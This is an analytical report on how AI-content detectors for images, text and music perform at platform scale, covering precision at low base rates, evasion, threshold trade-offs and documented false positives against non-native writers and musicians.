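How many of a detector's flags are wrong and how many fakes it misses in a day depend on its error rates, the number of uploads, and the share of uploads that are AI-made. In an invented example, a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, 10 million of them AI-made. Uploaders alter 2% of the AI items to evade detection, for example with a perturbation or a humanizer. The detector catches 20% of the altered items and 95% of the other AI items, and it wrongly flags 1% of real items.

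| Uploads per day | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, untouched | 9,800,000 | 9,310,000 | 490,000 |
| AI-made, treated | 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Real | 90,000,000 | 900,000 | 89,100,000 |

The detector still catches 93.5% of all AI items, so a platform that tracked only this figure would barely notice the evasion. But 160,000 of the 200,000 treated items get past the detector. Treated items are 2% of the AI content but about a quarter of what the detector misses, and they may include the fakes whose makers cared most about evading detection. If uploaders treated half of their AI items, the detector would catch only 57.5%.

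The detector also flags 900,000 real items, more than the 650,000 AI items it misses. Checking all 10.25 million flags at a minute each would take about 21,000 moderators working eight-hour days. Moderators may need more than a minute, because people who had only the clip in the video test described earlier did no better than if they had called every clip fake.

### Precision when AI content is rare

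Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If π is the share of uploads that are AI-made, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In the example, precision is 91%. The table shows how it changes with π. The last two columns use the rates that Yu and colleagues measured for a general-purpose model and a specialized detector on images that had circulated online.

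| Share of uploads that are AI-made | Example detector | Gemini 3.8 Flash | B-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| 10% | 91% | 81% | 56% |
| 1% | 49% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

Those test images were hard, so both systems might catch more on ordinary uploads. Catching more would help little in the bottom row, where even a detector that caught every AI item but wrongly flagged 1% of real ones would have a precision of 9%.

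The right value of π depends on whether the platform counts uploads or plays. The music service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, according to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These songs made up more than half of new uploads at the peak in June 2026, but only 1 to 3% of plays. With the example detector, about 99% of flagged uploads would be AI-made. But if the error rates were the same for popular and obscure music, human songs would account for roughly a quarter to a half of plays of flagged songs. The platform could truthfully report high precision even though listeners often saw the label on human work.

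The same problem affects precision figures from published tests. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors of AI music and found that the commercial service Ircam Amplify had a precision of 98.6%. More than two-thirds of the tracks in that test were AI-made, and the service caught 71% of those. Together, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.3%. If only 2% of the tracks had been AI-made, the same error rates would have given a precision of 39%.

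### Trying again until a fake passes

The example counts each upload once, but someone whose fake is caught can post another. As Carlini and Farid point out, a detector that catches 90% of fakes lets one through every ten attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − Tⁿ

With T = 0.9, the chance that at least one item gets through is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. If the detector caught 99%, the chance after ten attempts would be only 10%. In the platform example, if everyone whose AI item was caught submitted one new AI item, the number that passed would nearly double, from 650,000 to about 1.26 million.

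An uploader's repeated attempts to evade a detector are not fully independent. If ten generators were equally common, a detector that caught every fake from nine of them and none from the tenth would catch 90% of fakes overall. An uploader who used only one generator would then get through on the first try or never.

The platform can also block an account after three flags in a row. A forger facing the 90% detector would then have a 27% chance of getting a fake through before being blocked. For someone who posts only real items, the chance that any three given uploads are all flagged is one in a million at a 1% false positive rate. That figure assumes the detector wrongly flags everyone's work at the same rate. For a person whose real work it flags 30% of the time, the chance is nearly 3%.

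### Measured rates for images and text

A false positive rate of 1% is optimistic for images. The ten specialized visual detectors in Yu and colleagues' test wrongly flagged an average of 11.6% of 638 genuine photographs and caught about 28% of the AI images. Their false positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 26.5%. The lowest false positive rate among all 24 systems tested was 1.4%, or nine photographs.

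Processing can also make real images look fake. Gushchin and colleagues found that neural compression, which uses a neural network to compress and rebuild a picture, mainly increased false positives in conventional detectors. This is probably because the network rebuilds a picture in much the same way as a generator makes one. If phones or websites adopted this kind of compression, wrongful flags could increase without any change to the detector or to how people take photos.

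Commercial text detectors do much better on ordinary human writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark, and neither flagged any of them. Karr and colleagues also found no flags on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But zero flags in 200 texts can rule out only false-positive rates above about 1.5%, and a 1.5% rate would wrongly flag 1.35 million of 90 million real uploads.

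The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low rates when only the label "AI" counts. GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. Light use of AI has an even larger effect. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), researchers had an old Llama model make extremely minor edits to human texts. Pangram flagged 43% of the edited texts and GPTZero 65%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how much AI involvement the platform wants to detect.

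We may not know whether a recent text was written with AI. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those authors had probably used AI, so these figures are not false positive rates. A platform has the same problem with its uploads. It can test a detector on material from before generators were common, but people's writing, cameras and editing software have changed since then.

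### The dispute over non-native writers

The best-known complaint about text detectors is that they flag people who write in a second language. It comes mainly from Liang's 2023 study, discussed earlier, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes that study, describes a test of the cause. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after it simplified theirs. Plain, predictable wording apparently made the detectors more likely to flag an essay as AI-written.

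According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. That defence is reasonable for a tool that checks student essays, but it doesn't help a social media platform, where many posts are shorter. The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers but cites only anecdotal evidence for it.

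Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, provide the largest recent test. They ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after a native speaker had professionally edited them. These are false positive rates for some of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly involved no chatbot:

| Detector | Original | After editing |
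|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| FastDetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Another table in the paper gives different sizes for some of these changes, but the directions are the same. The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure bias directly. It does show that one detector can flag almost none of a set of non-native writing while another flags almost all of it. The early finding of bias was therefore probably right about those seven detectors, but it doesn't establish that every text detector treats non-native writers unfairly, so a platform would have to test its own detector.

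### Musicians whose work was flagged

Music detectors have the same trouble with unfamiliar human work. In Liu and colleagues' test, several open detectors made almost no errors on music like their training data, but most of the open detectors correctly classified less than 60% of 8,672 human tracks from before 2010. A method published by Deezer did best but still wrongly flagged 5.6% of those tracks. The commercial service Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, flagged 70.8% of the human tracks in the main test.

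Distributors, the companies that deliver songs to streaming services, already reject music on this kind of evidence. In April 2026, TuneCore accused the metal band Zao of using generative AI. VICE reports that the band had used the company for over a decade and couldn't reach a person who would explain the accusation. Zao posted images of its recording session, and TuneCore reversed its decision after the public complaint. The reason for the flag remained unclear (Metal Anarchy, *Zao*, 2026).

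The Jamaican singer Papa Michigan had less success. TuneCore refused to distribute his album because of one song, and he appealed, saying musicians had recorded the song entirely in a studio. He released the album without it in August 2026, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026). Evon Mullings, who runs a Jamaican music-rights organization, told the newspaper that such rejections are increasingly common and suggested that perfectly regular drums and heavy pitch correction can trigger a detector. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zao said it hadn't corrected its timing or even recorded to a click track.

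Boisvert (2026) reports in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that electronic music gets the most wrongful flags, including tracks from the 1980s. Images can also be wrongly flagged. Baldin (2026) reports in *From Ashes To New state their new album cover art* that X marked a post containing the band's album cover as made with AI in March 2026, although the band said it had paid an artist to create the cover.

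These cases rely largely on the artists' own accounts, and no distributor has published an error rate that would show how typical they are. They do show who can get a mistake corrected. Zao had recording files and an audience that could embarrass the company, and most uploaders lack at least one of these. Appealing to a distributor also doesn't remove an artist from private websites that list suspected AI music. The operator of one such site told 404 Media that false positives are "going to happen".

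### Lowering the threshold

A platform that notices evasion can lower its threshold τ to catch the altered items, but it will then flag more real photographs. In the earlier example with ten AI images and ten photographs, an attack that lowered every AI image's score by 0.34 cut the number caught at a threshold of 0.50 from eight to three. To catch eight again, the platform has to lower the threshold to 0.18, which raises the number of photographs wrongly flagged from one to five.

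At platform scale, even a small increase in the false positive rate outweighs the benefit of lowering the threshold to catch more treated items. In the example, only 160,000 treated items are left to catch, and each 0.1-percentage-point increase in the false positive rate adds 90,000 wrongful flags. If the rate rises from 1% to more than about 1.18%, the extra wrongful flags outnumber all the treated items the platform could still catch. A lower threshold would also catch more untouched items, but that reason to lower it applies whether or not anyone is evading the detector.

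Real detectors can be very sensitive to the choice of threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that FastDetectGPT wrongly flagged 1.7% of a benchmark's human texts at a threshold of 0.95, 13.1% at 0.75 and 47.3% at 0.25. GLTR's false positive rate rose from 0.05% at 0.95 to 21% at 0.75. GLTR's near-total failure in Park's test may therefore come mostly from an unsuitable default threshold.

A very strict rule reduces false positives but makes evasion easier. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes five detectors with thresholds set high enough to avoid any false positives on a set of human tracks. A track counted as AI-made only if all five agreed. This works well for assembling a reliable collection of AI music, but a forger would have to fool only one detector to evade it.

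### Making a genuine photograph look fake

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can use the reverse attack that Carlini and Farid demonstrated, then present the platform's label as proof that the event never happened. The attack may work without access to the detector. In the test of Hive described earlier, the service flagged about 31% of one set of photographs after perturbations computed on public detectors were added, compared with at most 18% before.

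Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph may not need to perturb it, because they can submit the original to several detectors and publish the worst result. If the ten visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested made errors independently, 72% of genuine photographs would get a flag from at least one. Their errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but not below 26.5%, the share that a single detector flagged.

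An ordinary appeal process doesn't help, because usually only the uploader can appeal, and this uploader wants the label. The photographer would need a way to challenge a label on someone else's post, and could support the challenge with the original file or signed metadata from the camera. The platform could also look for earlier copies of the picture. None of the studies covered here documents anyone using a perturbation this way, but it can be done with existing techniques.

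### How much error each use can tolerate

Suppose that a wrongful flag does k times as much harm as a correct flag does good. The flags then do more good than harm overall only if

F < πT / ((1 − π)k)

The values of k in this table are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. The limits are calculated for a detector that catches 93.5% of AI items.

| What the platform does with a flag | k | Highest acceptable F if 10% of uploads are AI-made | If 1% are |
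|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a label that the uploader can contest | 9 | 1.2% | 0.10% |
| Withholds payment | 99 | 0.10% | 0.0095% |
| Removes the item | 999 | 0.010% | 0.00095% |

Withholding payment ranks below removing a post because a platform can hold the money during an appeal and pay it later, whereas a news post restored after a week has lost most of its audience. The order could change for someone who depends on each month's income.

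A platform would struggle even to verify the stricter limits. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01%, it would need to test the detector on about 30,000 items known to be genuine and get no flags. Those items would also have to resemble what its users upload.

Some researchers who build music detectors advise against automatic penalties. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) calls false positives an "asymmetric threat" and recommends that a person make the decision, with the detector's score as supporting evidence. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) asks for a way to appeal when a flag could cost artists money. Removal needs stronger evidence than any other action, but the music store Bandcamp allows it on weak evidence. Its January 2026 policy reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion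 of being AI-generated" (quoted in Ferguson, *The Exorcism of the Uncanny*) and asks users to report suspected cases.

Evasion has little effect on labels that tell viewers about ordinary AI content, since 9.31 million of the 9.35 million AI items flagged in the example come from people who did nothing to hide them. It does more damage to labels meant to warn about deliberate deception, because most items treated to evade detection never get a label. Removal would miss the same items, and it also has the strictest limit on wrongful flags.

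Payment decisions based only on how a song sounds are also easy to evade. When Liu and colleagues changed the pitch or timing of AI tracks, Deezer's published method missed 93.6% of them. But people who upload songs to collect royalties also need plays, and fake plays leave evidence separate from the audio. Up to 85% of the plays of AI songs on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, according to 凤凰网. A service that withholds payment for fraudulent plays doesn't have to decide whether a person or AI made the music, so altering the sound won't help the fraudster.

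A statistical estimate of how much content is AI-made tolerates evasion best. In the example, the detector flags 10.25% of uploads. A platform that knew F was 1%, and believed T was 95% because it had tested only untouched items, would estimate the AI share as

(10.25% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 9.84%

With a true share of 10%, the evasion has little effect on the estimate. Even if uploaders treated a fifth of their AI items, the estimate would be 8.4%. Errors in F matter more when AI content is rare. If the true share were 0.1% and F were 1.1% instead of the assumed 1%, the platform would estimate about 0.2%, twice the true share.

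Two detectors can also give similar estimates of how much text is AI-generated while disagreeing about individual articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero disagreed on 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. At those rates, if Pangram flagged 10% of a large collection, GPTZero would flag 9.6%, because most of the disagreements would cancel out. If Pangram flagged only 1%, GPTZero would flag 2.8%.
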